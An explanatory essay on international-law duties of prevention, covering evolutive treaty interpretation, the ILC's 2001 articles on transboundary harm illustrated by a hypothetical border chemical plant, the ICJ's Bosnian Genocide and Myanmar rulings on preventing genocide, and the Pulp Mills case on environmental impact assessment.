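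The Court did not recognise environmental impact assessment as a requirement of customary law. Boldizsár Nagy, who had been one of Hungary's counsel, argued at a conference 25 years later that it should have, as Köböl-Benda (2023) reports in *Gabcikovo Nagymaros Project Case Judgment 25 Years On*.

### When a treaty term may change its meaning

Paragraph 112 is an example of evolutive interpretation, which means reading a treaty term by its meaning at the time it is applied, where the parties are taken to have intended this. Interpretation usually starts with Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The article does not specify whether this is the meaning at the time of signature or today.

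The ICJ had dealt with the question in 1971, in its advisory opinion on Namibia. After the First World War the League of Nations had put the territory, then called South West Africa, under South African administration as a "sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa was still there half a century later, although the UN had ended its mandate. The Court said it had to start from the parties' intentions at the time. But it found that concepts such as the "well-being and development" of the territory's people were by definition evolutionary, so the founders of the League must be taken to have accepted that their meaning could change. By 1971 the trust could only mean self-determination and independence. The Court added that a treaty must be interpreted within the whole legal system in force at the time of interpretation, a statement Hungary relied on heavily in 1997.

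The Iron Rhine arbitration of 2005 concerned a railway from Antwerp to Germany across Dutch territory. Belgium had a right of passage under a treaty of 1839 and wanted to bring the disused line back into heavy service. The Netherlands wanted protection for the nature reserves and homes beside it. The tribunal acknowledged that the dispute was not over a generic term but over new technical developments in the capacity and operation of railways. It still preferred an evolutive reading because that would keep the treaty effective. Belgium's right therefore covered a modern railway, subject to modern environmental protection. Citing the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment, the tribunal treated the protective measures as part of the project and divided the costs between the two states.

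The clearest statement of the method came four years later, in the International Court of Justice's *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights (Costa Rica v. Nicaragua)* (2009). An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan River for purposes of *comercio*. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word covered only trade in goods, so the right did not extend to boats carrying tourists. The Court held that the word's present meaning, which includes services, applied even if its 1858 meaning had been narrower.

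A court presumes, as a general rule, that the parties intended a term's meaning to evolve if two conditions are met. The parties must have used a generic term whose meaning they must have known was likely to evolve, and the treaty must run for a very long time or have no fixed end. *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (Bjorge, 2011) notes that lawyers associated this technique mainly with human rights treaties, and that it had been less evident in general international law.

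The presumption is convenient, but the intention it attributes to the parties is partly constructed. Anyone negotiating in Central America in 1858 is very unlikely to have had a view about tourist boats. The real test is whether a sensible negotiator who chose such a broad word for such a long-lasting treaty could complain about the result.

### The objection from consent

States are bound by treaties because they agreed to them, so a court that updates a treaty may be imposing terms they never accepted. Bedjaoui (1997) developed this objection in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bedjaoui*, although he voted with the majority on the outcome. In his view, the normal rule is a "fixed reference" to the law in force when the parties signed. A "mobile reference" to later law is an exception, and he thought Namibia was an exceptional case. He argued that the states that signed in 1977 could not have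 had future law in mind, because it did not exist, and that a State "cannot incur unknown obligations." Replacing the law they knew with later law would amount to revising the treaty, which requires the consent of both.

Bedjaoui also distinguished the definition of a thing from the law that applies to it. In his view, the idea of a sacred trust had changed since 1920, but the environment was still water, air, earth and vegetation. He nevertheless agreed that new law could enter the treaty through Articles 15, 19 and 20. Because the parties had promised "protection" without qualifying the word, he reasoned that respecting their will meant reading this open wording by the criteria of each period.

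Weeramantry (1997), in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Weeramantry*, took a much broader view. He argued that environmental impact assessment must continue for as long as a large project operates, because no study made beforehand can anticipate every danger. He also argued that this continuing assessment must use the standards of the day. If an undertaking begun under a treaty of 1950 is still running in 2000, the environmental standards of 2000 apply to it. The date of signature governs whether the treaty is valid, but not how the parties apply it.

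In support, Weeramantry compared environmental treaties with human rights treaties. He cited the *Tyrer* case of 1978, in which the European Court of Human Rights called its convention a "living instrument", and concluded that no action under an old treaty should be permissible if people now consider it environmentally unsound. His conclusion goes well beyond "proper weight" in paragraph 140. It would apply whatever the parties had written, so it does little to answer a government that says it never agreed. His argument from unexpected consequences is stronger because it does not depend on a change in the law.

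### A changing term and a fixed duty of care

An old treaty can come to require something new in two ways, which lawyers often confuse. The first is that a word changes its meaning. In the San Juan case, the facts about the boats and the river were not in doubt, and Costa Rica won because *comercio* now covers more than it once did. The second is that the facts change while the words and their meaning stay the same, as can happen with a duty of care. A driver who must take reasonable care has to slow down in fog, even though the traffic code has not changed.

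The original plan for the Danube project guaranteed the old riverbed at least 50 cubic metres of water per second, which could rise to 200 in the growing season. Under a temporary agreement of 1995, the annual average was 400. If hydrologists had established that the lower flow would ruin the groundwater, a court could have required more water by applying the existing meaning of "impaired" in Article 15 to the new measurements.

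One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the state would have been in breach at the outset if it had known then what it knows now. The answer is yes for the flow in the riverbed, but no for the tourist boats if *comercio* meant only goods in 1858, because new knowledge would not have brought passengers within that meaning.

The objection from consent has much less force against a fixed duty. A state that promised reasonable care agreed to a level of effort that depends on the circumstances, including the known danger. It did not know in advance how much effort the duty would require, but that is true of many promises, including a promise to defend an ally. Judges applying the duty do not have to guess what the negotiators would have thought about a word. Bedjaoui himself supplied much of this argument. He wrote that environmental damage was a known factor before and after 1977, and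 that the progress had been in the scientific explanation of the damage and the technical means of limiting it. These changes in facts do not create an "unknown obligation", because the parties had already promised to avoid the harm.

Part of the objection still holds. Reasonable care may come to cost far more than a government expected, although a standard of reasonableness already allows for cost and capacity. The harder problem is that "standards" can change because of new knowledge or new preferences. If experts tighten a limit because new measurements show that a pollutant is more dangerous, the limit is good evidence of what a careful state would do, even for a state that took no part in drafting it. But if governments tighten it because their voters now value wetlands more than electricity, they have made a new choice, and a state that did not join them can reasonably ask why it should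 be bound. Paragraph 140 mentions scientific insights and new norms in the same sentence without distinguishing these cases. The 2011 seabed opinion, which interpreted older mining regulations in light of newer ones, raises the same problem.

Suppose a government licensed a chemical works in 1950, and toxicologists discovered in 1990 that its fumes had been harmful all along. If the government had promised its neighbour to prevent harmful fumes, it would have to reconsider the licence, and it could not object that it never consented to modern toxicology. Hungary and Slovakia had obligations of this kind in Articles 15 and 19 of their treaty, but most neighbours have no treaty about a particular factory. They need a general rule on when a state must reassess a risk and what it must then do.

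## The 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm

The nearest thing to a general rule for a factory that no treaty covers is a set of nineteen articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles require a state to find out which activities on its territory could seriously harm other countries, control those activities and keep monitoring them as knowledge grows. They emerged indirectly from two decades of argument about who should pay when a lawful activity causes harm.

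### Why prevention became a separate subject

Since 1955 the Commission had been working on state responsibility, which concerns wrongful acts. This work did not cover cases where a government permits a lawful activity, such as nuclear power, and takes proper care, but the activity still damages a neighbouring state. In 1978 the Commission made liability for such harm a separate topic.

In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, Pemmaraju (2023), the last of the topic's three special rapporteurs, recounts the dispute that followed. His predecessor, Julio Barboza, at first wanted the state to be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for the harm even if it had done nothing wrong. Opponents replied that the activities were lawful. Barboza then proposed that the state be responsible only for failing to exercise due diligence, while the operator, the company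 running the plant, would pay regardless of fault.

Developing countries had a further objection, which came from the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Gas from a pesticide plant controlled by an American multinational, Union Carbide, killed thousands of people in India. The gas did not cross a border, but the case raised the question of whether a host government should answer for risks that a foreign company understood far better than the government. Barboza proposed in 1989 that a state should have duties only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. He later added a presumption that the state did know, but this did not satisfy the developing countries.

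Prevention caused the Commission less trouble than compensation. In 1992 it decided to deal with the two separately, and in 1997 it gave prevention priority because that work was well advanced. Some governments, including Britain and Japan, would have preferred to drop compensation altogether.

The Commission recommended that states turn the articles into a convention, but they never did. The General Assembly took note of the text, as Pemmaraju puts it, and in December 2007 commended it to governments "without prejudice to any future action". It had treated the companion principles on compensation in much the same way a year earlier, in *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006). The articles therefore bind a state only where they match customary law. This match is much easier to show for the basic duty of prevention, which the Commission traced to the Trail Smelter award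 and the ICJ's 1996 opinion, than for details such as time limits.

### Which activities, and what risk

Suppose a company wants to build a pesticide plant three kilometres from a border, with a town downwind on the other side. The plant would store a large quantity of poisonous gas. Engineers put the chance of a major leak at 1 in 2,000 a year and expect such a leak to kill about 300 people in the town. Over forty years of operation, the chance of at least one major leak is about 2 per cent.

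Article 1 applies to activities that international law does not prohibit and that risk causing significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The plant clearly qualifies, since its gas would drift across the border. The state that has the plant in its territory or under its jurisdiction or control is the "state of origin" and has the main duties. The state can breach these duties without the plant becoming unlawful.

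Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the harm must arise from the physical nature of the activity. The word "physical" excludes the effects of monetary or social policy, such as a rise in interest rates that causes unemployment in a neighbouring country. The articles cover a weapons depot because it might explode by accident, but not because a government might use the weapons in a war. An earlier draft, which the International Law Commission (2001) circulated that June, expressly excluded consequences that flow from "an intervening policy decision". The final text drops those words but keeps the example of the depot. Limiting the articles to physical consequences made the project manageable, but it leaves unclear whether they cover harm done through software, including AI systems.

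The articles are also narrower in geographic scope than the ICJ's 1996 opinion. They protect other states' territory, and their ships and platforms at sea, but not the high seas or Antarctica themselves.

Article 2 defines the risk to include a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The commentary explains that the threshold depends on the combined effect of an accident's likelihood and severity. The gas leak is a low-probability disaster. Waste water from the plant that would almost certainly cut catches at a fishery across the border poses a high probability of significant harm. A 1 in 2,000 chance of damaging the same fishery would fall outside the articles, because the commentary excludes a very low probability of harm that is merely significant.

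The Commission did not prescribe a formula for combining probability and severity. Multiplying them gives 0.15 expected deaths a year for the gas leak (300 ÷ 2,000). A 15 per cent yearly chance of a single death gives the same figure, although most people, and most regulators, would treat the two dangers quite differently. The Commission chose the word "includes" to show that the definition covers a spectrum of risks, so officials still have to use judgement about cases in the middle, such as a 1 in 50 chance of fouling a town's water for a month.

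"Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, which is a lower threshold than the "serious consequence" in Trail Smelter. According to the commentary, a loss that is not significant now may become so as scientific knowledge or "human appreciation" of a resource changes. The commentary does not distinguish new facts from new preferences, and neither did paragraph 140 of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros judgment.

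### Risks that nobody noticed

The test of risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. The articles therefore still apply when an operator underestimates a danger or has never thought about it. But harm alone does not prove that there was a risk beforehand. If no informed observer could have been aware of the danger at the time, the activity did not involve a risk in the legal sense.

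The articles apply for as long as an activity goes on. According to the commentary, an earthquake can make a safe reservoir dangerous, and new scientific knowledge can have the same effect by revealing a weakness in a structure or its materials. This largely settles the case of the chemical works that a government licensed in 1950. If nobody could have known about the toxic fumes before 1990, the state did not breach its duty of prevention in those years. Once toxicologists reported their findings, running the works became a risky activity and the state had to act, even though the factory had not changed.

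Under the Commission's commentary to Article 3, a state must also take appropriate measures to identify risky activities rather than wait to be told about them, and this obligation continues over time. The word "knowingly" in *Corfu Channel* had seemed to give states an advantage if they stayed ignorant, and this duty removes much of that advantage.

It also declined to attach a list of dangerous activities, partly because technology would soon make any list out of date. The pollution treaties had avoided naming particular equipment for the same reason.

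### How much care Article 3 requires

The central duty, in Article 3, is to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other states. A state may settle for minimising the risk only where it cannot fully prevent the harm.

Paragraph 7 of the commentary classes this as an obligation of due diligence. The state must make its best efforts, but it does not guarantee that no harm will occur. It must pass suitable laws, enforce them and monitor the operators, but it need not run the plants itself. The Commission cites the pollution of the Rhine in 1986 by chemicals from the firm Sandoz, after which the Swiss government accepted responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

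The care required is proportionate to the hazard, much as the Alabama arbitrators held. A plant that could kill 300 people needs stricter rules and more vigorous inspection than one that might stain a riverbank. Paragraph 11 lists other factors, including the operation's size, location, climate and materials.

The same paragraph adds that a procedure that is reasonable today may not be reasonable in the future, and that due diligence therefore requires a state "to keep abreast of technological changes and scientific developments". This follows because, if the standard of reasonable care changes with knowledge, a government that stops following the science can no longer tell whether its rules are adequate. The duty is both to learn about new developments and to adjust the rules in response.

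The sentence appears in the commentary, not in the article itself, so its authority depends on how persuasively it interprets "appropriate measures". It does not specify how quickly a state must react or whether the state must pay for original research. Keeping abreast most naturally means following what others discover. Article 7 goes further for particular projects by requiring someone to study the danger before the state approves them.

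Under paragraph 14, appropriate measures may include precautions against serious or irreversible damage even when new findings fall short of full scientific certainty, subject to the state's capacity.

Under paragraph 17, the standard is the care expected of a good government, which differs between a state with a developed economy and one that is "not so well placed". A rich country might have to install continuous gas sensors and employ specialist inspectors, while regular visits and a working alarm might be enough in a poorer one. But even a poor state must have some laws, administrative machinery and monitoring of dangerous activities.

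In the case of the border plant, the hazard supports a stricter standard of care, while a poor state's limited capacity supports a more lenient one. The gas is just as deadly to the town whichever government licensed the plant. A poor state that cannot supervise a very dangerous plant can refuse to permit it, which takes fairly few resources, but the country may badly need the jobs, and officials can refuse a dangerous plant only if they know that it is dangerous. The Bhopal disaster had made developing countries wary on this point.

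### The border plant, from application to operation

Articles 6 to 12 set out a procedure for meeting the general duty. Under Article 6, the company needs the state's permission before it builds the plant, and again before any major change, such as doubling the amount of gas it stores. Existing plants also need permission, so the state must review old licences, although the commentary allows operators a suitable period to adapt. If the company breaks the conditions of its permission, the state must act and, where necessary, withdraw the permission.

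Article 7 requires an assessment of possible transboundary harm before the state decides whether to authorise an activity. The company will usually carry out the assessment, but the state must have an authority evaluate it and must accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The Commission left the detailed contents of the assessment to national law. The ICJ recognised environmental impact assessment as a duty under customary law only in 2010.

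Suppose the assessment finds that a second containment wall and a smaller gas store would reduce the chance of a leak to 1 in 20,000 a year and the likely deaths to 100. Expected deaths would fall thirtyfold, from 0.15 to 0.005 a year. If the changes cost 8 million dollars on a 200-million-dollar plant, a state that did not require them could hardly claim to have taken all appropriate measures.

Because a risk remains, Article 8 requires the state to notify its neighbour and send it the technical information the assessment is based on. The state must then wait up to six months for the neighbour's response before making its decision. Article 14 lets the state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but it must still share as much as it can.

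The neighbour replies that the plant should stand forty kilometres inland. Under Article 9, either state can ask for consultations, which both must conduct in good faith to seek a solution that balances their interests fairly. Article 10 lists what they should weigh:

- the degree of risk and the means of preventing or repairing the harm
- the importance of the plant to the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the neighbour
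- the risk to the environment
- each side's willingness to share the cost of prevention
- whether the plant would still be viable after paying for prevention, and whether it could move or use another process
- the standards that the neighbour and other countries apply to similar plants

The Commission gave none of these factors priority. If moving inland would make the plant unprofitable, that counts against the neighbour's proposal. If the neighbour offers to pay part of the cost, the state of origin may reasonably have to accept a safer but more expensive design. Under the last factor, the neighbour also has to explain any demand for precautions that it does not require of its own factories.

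If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead. The Commission refused to give the neighbour a veto, because the activity is lawful and a veto would let one country block another's development. The state must still take the neighbour's interests into account, and going ahead does not extinguish any legal claim the neighbour may have. This is a weakness for the people in the town, because their government can insist on being heard but not on a safer site. Many Commission members also opposed compulsory settlement of disputes. Under the articles, either state can instead have the dispute sent to an impartial fact-finding commission, whose report both must consider in good faith.

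The neighbour has some protection even if nobody notifies it. Under Article 11, it can ask the state of origin to reconsider if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it faces a significant risk and documents those grounds. During the consultations that follow, it can request measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity. A request to reconsider requires far less proof than Hungary needed to justify abandoning its dam, which was a grave and imminent peril.

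The state of origin still has duties after it permits the plant. Suppose that ten years after the plant opens, toxicologists find that the gas kills at half the concentration they had assumed, so a leak would probably kill 250 people rather than 100. Article 12 requires the state to share this finding promptly. The state must also reconsider the safety conditions in light of paragraph 11 and update the emergency plan that Article 16 requires. It doesn't necessarily have to close the plant, because a smaller gas store or a better warning system might be enough.

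### Harm despite due diligence

If the state has done all this and a valve still fails, killing eighty people across the border, the state has not breached its obligation of conduct. Under the law of state responsibility, it therefore owes the victims nothing. The Commission had taken up this problem in 1978, and the articles on prevention left it unsolved.

The International Law Commission followed the 2001 articles with its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), which aim at "prompt and adequate compensation". Under Principle 4, each state should make the operator, or another suitable person or body, liable without proof of fault. It should also require insurance or another financial guarantee and, in appropriate cases, set up an industry-wide fund. Under Principle 5, the state of origin must notify the countries at risk and organise a response soon after an accident, and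 it should rely on the best available scientific data and technology for that response.

The townspeople could therefore sue the company without proving that anyone had been careless. Under Principle 6, their remedies in the plant's home country should be no worse than those of local victims. If their losses were 120 million dollars, the insurance paid 50 million and an industry fund paid 30 million, 40 million would remain uncovered. The state of origin "should" then ensure that additional money is available. The Commission deliberately did not fix the state's share, and noted that existing law essentially accepts liability of the state itself only for activities in outer space.

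The principles are not binding, and the Commission took no position on which parts reflect customary law. A government that ignores them may leave victims with very little compensation. The principles also do not replace the duty of prevention. A state that failed to inspect the plant remains responsible for its own negligence even if the company pays for the damage.

Liability without fault has another advantage when knowledge is changing, because it gives companies a reason to look for dangers that the regulator has not yet noticed. A company that pays only for carelessness can defend itself by showing that it followed the accepted methods of the day, but one that pays for every leak cannot. The incentive weakens if the law caps the company's liability, as the 2006 commentary allows, or if the company has too little money to pay.

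## The Bosnian Genocide judgment of 2007 and the capacity to act

The 2001 articles deal with dangerous activities that a state hosts or controls. A government may also be able to prevent harm in another country because it pays, arms or advises the people about to cause it. When the ICJ (2007) ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide, it had to decide how much such a government must do.

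Bosnia relied on the 1948 Genocide Convention, which defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group in whole or in part. In Article I, the member states undertake to prevent and punish genocide, but the article does not specify how hard they must try.

### Srebrenica and Belgrade

During the war of 1992 to 1995, the Bosnian Serbs had a self-declared state and an army under General Ratko Mladić. On 11 July 1995 this army overran Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area. Over the next days its soldiers separated the Muslim men and boys from their families and killed them. Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007), in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, put the death toll at over 7,000, while AP's *Myanmar is the first state found responsible for genocide* gives at least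 8,000.

The government in Belgrade, then led by Slobodan Milošević, had given the Bosnian Serbs a great deal of money and military support and paid the salaries of many of their officers. The judges still held that Serbia had not committed the genocide. A state is responsible for an armed group's acts only if the group depends on it completely, or if the state directs or effectively controls the operation in which they occur. By July 1995 the Bosnian Serb leaders had some real independence, and nobody had proved that Belgrade directed the massacre.

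The Court also rejected a charge of complicity, because the evidence did not show that Belgrade sent aid with clear knowledge that the Bosnian Serb commanders had decided to kill the men. The commanders seem to have made that decision only on about 12 or 13 July, after taking the town. However, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, by twelve votes to three.

### All means reasonably available

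In paragraph 430 the judges classed the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide as far as possible. It is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and might have helped. The judges called due diligence critically important here and said a court must assess it on the facts of each case.

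In assessing due diligence, the Court first considered a state's capacity to influence people likely to commit genocide or already committing it. This capacity depends on the state's distance from the events and on its political and other links with the main actors. It also has legal limits, because a state may use only means that international law permits.

Suppose a militia is preparing to attack a minority. One state pays 60 per cent of the militia's budget, another borders the area but has no dealings with the militia, and a third is far away but has a powerful air force. The state funding the militia must do the most, since it can threaten to stop the money. The neighbour can pass on warnings and let refugees in. The distant state can protest, impose sanctions and press for action at the UN, but the Convention does not entitle it to bomb the militia.

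Most earlier cases, including Huber's award and *Corfu Channel*, had tied the duty to territory. Under the 2007 test, a state can owe a duty to people in another country even if its officials never meet them.

A state cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. The judges reasoned that this is usually hard to prove and that several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. Without this rule, three governments that each supplied a third of a militia's fuel could each argue that the other two would have kept its trucks running, and all three would escape responsibility.

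### What Belgrade should have known

A state's duty to act arises as soon as it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. This threshold is lower than the one for complicity, which requires the state at least to have been aware that genocide was about to happen or was under way. The threshold also settles the doubt over the word "knowingly" in *Corfu Channel* for cases of genocide.

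In paragraphs 434 to 438 the Court applied the test to Serbia and found that its influence over the Bosnian Serbs was unlike that of any other party to the Genocide Convention. In 1993 the Court had also ordered Serbia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, including by forces under its influence. The Court found that although Serbia could not have been certain that genocide was coming, it could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk once the Bosnian Serb army had decided to occupy the Srebrenica enclave. By the Court's chronology, the duty therefore arose before the commanders had decided on the massacre.

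On 14 July, while the killing was going on, Milošević told the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, that he was powerless. An American general, Wesley Clark, later testified that Milošević said he had warned Mladić, who did not listen. Milošević denied saying this. The judges said that a claim of powerlessness hardly fitted his government's known influence, and that Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative to prevent the massacre. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could definitely have stopped it, because it was enough that Serbia had means to do so and plainly did not use them.

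Serbia was a fairly easy case because it had done nothing to prevent the genocide. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a warning by telephone would have been enough, or whether Belgrade should have stopped paying the Bosnian Serb officers.

### Must the harm occur?

In paragraph 431 the Court added that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if someone commits genocide or a related act that the Convention prohibits, such as attempted genocide. A government that ignores a serious risk has not committed a breach if the would-be perpetrators change their minds before committing any such act.

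The judges relied on Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, the secondary rules of 2001. Under that article, a State breaches an obligation "requiring a State to prevent a given event" when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues (UN General Assembly, *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). The International Law Commission's commentary, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, gives the example of the Trail smelter, where the breach lasted as long as the fumes continued.

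This is a rule about time, and it does not fit easily with paragraph 430. If the duty is to make an effort, a state would presumably breach it when the effort was due and the state did not make it. The drafting history also raises doubts about the Court's reading. In 1999 the International Law Commission deleted Ago's draft Article 23, which had made the event an express condition of breach, and kept only the sentence on timing, which became Article 14(3). The Commission was retreating from Ago's classification generally, so the deletion doesn't prove that it rejected his point. But the Court arguably read into the surviving sentence a condition that the drafters had removed.

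Requiring harm also makes responsibility depend on luck. The pesticide plant on the border had a 2 per cent chance of a major leak in forty years. If a breach required a leak, a government that never inspected the plant would have a 98 per cent chance of committing no breach in that time, even though it neglected its duty to prevent leaks every day.

There are still reasons to require that a genocide occurred. If a danger never materialized, a court has little evidence of how serious it was, and without the requirement, hostile governments could sue each other over atrocities that never happened. The Court applied the rule in 2015, when it found that neither Serbia nor Croatia had committed genocide in their war and so held neither responsible for failing to prevent it.

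On 19 November 2026 the Court changed its position in a case The Gambia had brought against Myanmar over the army's 2017 operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. By nine votes to six, the judges found that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first such finding against any state. Civilians had also joined the army in the violence. The international lawyer Frulli (2026), in *Il caso Myanmar e il principio di prevenzione*, explains that the judges lacked the evidence to attribute all of the civilians' acts to the state, or to establish that the civilians themselves intended to destroy the Rohingya. Under the 2007 rule, this would have made it hard to hold Myanmar responsible for failing to prevent genocide by the civilians. The Court held instead that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide without a finding that genocide occurred. According to Frulli, a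 claimant must prove that the state knew of a serious risk, had the means to counter it and manifestly failed to use them. Her summary of this test mentions only actual knowledge, but the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) confirms that the Court kept the words "should normally have been aware".

Two of the dissenting judges criticized the change, according to *World Court (ICJ) finds a country committed genocide for the first time* (interestofjustice, 2026), an advocacy newsletter that quotes them second-hand, so the quotations may be unreliable. Judge Tomka objected that the Court had abandoned its settled case law. Judge Nolte warned that every state must now expect claims that it was not diligent enough in preventing "a genocide which has not occurred".

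Nolte's worry is fair, but the other conditions limit such claims, since the risk must be serious and the failure manifest. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court also requires proof of a failure to prevent "at a high level of certainty". This is less than the "fully conclusive" evidence it requires for genocide itself, but far more than a suspicion. The new rule also fits an obligation of conduct better, because under it the Court judges the government by what it did about the danger it faced.

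The change does not settle the question for every duty of prevention. In 2007 the judges expressly confined their account of prevention to the Genocide Convention, and treaties differ in their wording. If a state has promised that an event will not happen, it makes sense to find a breach only once the event happens. But when a state has promised to take appropriate steps, as the host of an embassy does, leaving the embassy unguarded while an angry crowd gathers should be a breach even if the crowd goes home without doing any harm. Duties such as notifying a neighbour about a dangerous plant are clearer still, because a state breaks them by staying silent. Harm mostly affects the remedy. A neighbour that has suffered no damage can ask for a declaration, an end to the neglect and assurances about the future, but it has no loss to be compensated for.

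### Why Serbia paid nothing

Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, despite the enormous harm it had suffered. In paragraph 462 the Court held that it could award compensation only if it concluded, with sufficient certainty, that the genocide would have been averted had Serbia done its duty. Nobody had shown that Serbia's influence would have been enough. The Court therefore treated its declaration that Serbia had breached the Convention as sufficient satisfaction.

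This ruling is compatible with paragraph 430, where it did not matter whether effort would have succeeded, because that paragraph concerns whether Serbia broke its duty and this ruling concerns what damage followed. But together they leave the victims in a poor position. If real pressure from Belgrade had a 40 per cent chance of stopping the killing, it would have saved 2,800 of 7,000 lives on average, but under its all-or-nothing approach the Court would probably value the lost chance at zero.

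Courts can hold a state liable without proof that its diligence would have prevented the harm. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on about 350 men who were captured by Bosnian Serb forces after Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica let them leave their compound. It put the men's chance of survival, had they stayed, at 10 per cent, and held the Netherlands liable for 10 per cent of their relatives' damages. The ICJ itself was more flexible in 2022, when it required Uganda to prove that particular injuries in the Congolese district of Ituri, which Uganda had occupied, had *not* resulted from its lack of vigilance. But as an occupying power, Uganda had a control over Ituri that Serbia lacked over Srebrenica.

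### Is influence a good measure?

When a state's duty grows with its influence, the governments that can do most have the greatest obligations, and a small, distant country is not required to do the impossible. The usual objection is that a state might then benefit from being ignorant or weak. A foreign ministry could stop reading its reports from a troubled region, or a government could avoid gaining influence there.

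The "should normally have been aware" test limits a state's ability to plead ignorance. It works best against a state with close links to the perpetrators, which can hardly claim to have heard nothing. It is less effective against a state that never looked, because the 2007 judgment contains no express duty to seek information, unlike the commentary to the 2001 articles on transboundary harm.

The legal limits on a state's capacity to act in paragraph 430 are those of international law, so a government could not plead that its own statutes prevented it from stopping arms exports, any more than Britain could in the *Alabama* case. A state that cuts off a militia to escape responsibility may also be doing what the duty requires, provided that it acts in time. A state that kept its distance for years, and so has little influence when the crisis comes, is a harder case. Its duty under the test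 is lighter, and perhaps it should be, since that state did not arm the killers either. Whether a lack of means should lower the standard in other fields is more disputed. The 2011 seabed opinion applied the same standard to richer and poorer sponsoring states, whereas climate law allows for differences in capability.

Disputes about influence are unavoidable, because a state asked to restrain a group it supports will nearly always say that the group does not listen. Judges can look at money, weapons and past obedience, but these are only rough guides to influence. The Court's requirement of a manifest failure allows for honest misjudgement, but it probably also lets a government avoid responsibility by protesting in public while continuing its shipments.

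Later cases have tested parts of the 2007 judgment. Russia claimed that it had invaded Ukraine in 2022 to stop a genocide. In an interim order, the Court restated the legal limits from paragraph 430 and doubted that the Convention allows a state to use force on another state's territory for that purpose. In 2024 Nicaragua asked for an order against Germany over its arms exports to Israel. The Court repeated the 2007 test but declined to make the order, noting that German law required an assessment of each export and that the value of licences had fallen from about 200 million euros in October 2023 to about 1 million in March 2024. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of arming a militia that was committing genocide in Darfur. That case would have been a close test of a sponsor's influence, but the Court removed it from its list in May 2025 because the Emirates had never accepted its jurisdiction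 over such disputes.

In the Myanmar case, capacity was easy to establish because the civilians were acting on Myanmar's own territory beside its own troops. The new rule on timing may matter more to foreign governments. Written pleadings in South Africa's case accusing Israel of genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies, are due until May 2029, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). Frulli argues that states which arm or support Israel must assess the risk and use the means they have without waiting for that judgment. The 2007 judgment already required them to act on a serious risk, but a government could still hope to avoid responsibility if the Court eventually found no genocide, a defence that is much weaker after November 2026.

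## Pulp Mills and the duty to assess environmental impact

A government has to find out that a serious risk exists before it can act on it. Under the 2001 articles on transboundary harm, states should have dangerous projects assessed before approving them, but the articles are not binding, and it was unclear whether customary law contained the same duty. The ICJ settled the question in 2010, in a dispute about wood-pulp mills. It held that international law requires an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's possible harm to the environment, before a state allows an industrial project that puts a neighbour at significant risk.

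### Two mills on a shared river

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, the two countries set up a joint commission, CARU, and agreed on a procedure for works that might affect the river. The state planning the works must inform CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether they might cause significant damage to the other state. If CARU decides they might, or cannot decide, the planning state must send its neighbour the technical details, and the neighbour has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two governments have another 180 days to negotiate.

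In July 2002 the Spanish company ENCE gave Uruguay's environmental agency an assessment of a mill it planned near the town of Fray Bentos. CARU asked Uruguay for a copy in October and again the following April, but received only a summary written for the public. Uruguay authorised the mill on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the full assessment eighteen days later. In February 2005 it authorised a second mill, Orion, which the Finnish company Botnia planned to build a few kilometres downstream. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) calls Orion one of the largest pulp mills in the world. ENCE gave up its site in 2006, but Orion opened in November 2007.

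Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice in May 2006. In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, and by eleven to three that it had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the river.

Uruguay raised several defences on procedure. It said that the companies themselves had told CARU about the mills, but the Court held that the state had to do so. It relied on an understanding the two foreign ministers reached in March 2004, but it had never sent CARU the information it promised under that understanding. It also argued that the foundations of the Orion mill were only preparatory work. The Court treated them as part of the construction, which Uruguay had no right to authorise while the two governments were still negotiating.

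Argentina wanted construction to stop until the Court had ruled. The judges held that Uruguay could go ahead at its own risk once the negotiations had failed in February 2006. This matches the International Law Commission's refusal in 2001 to give neighbouring states a veto.

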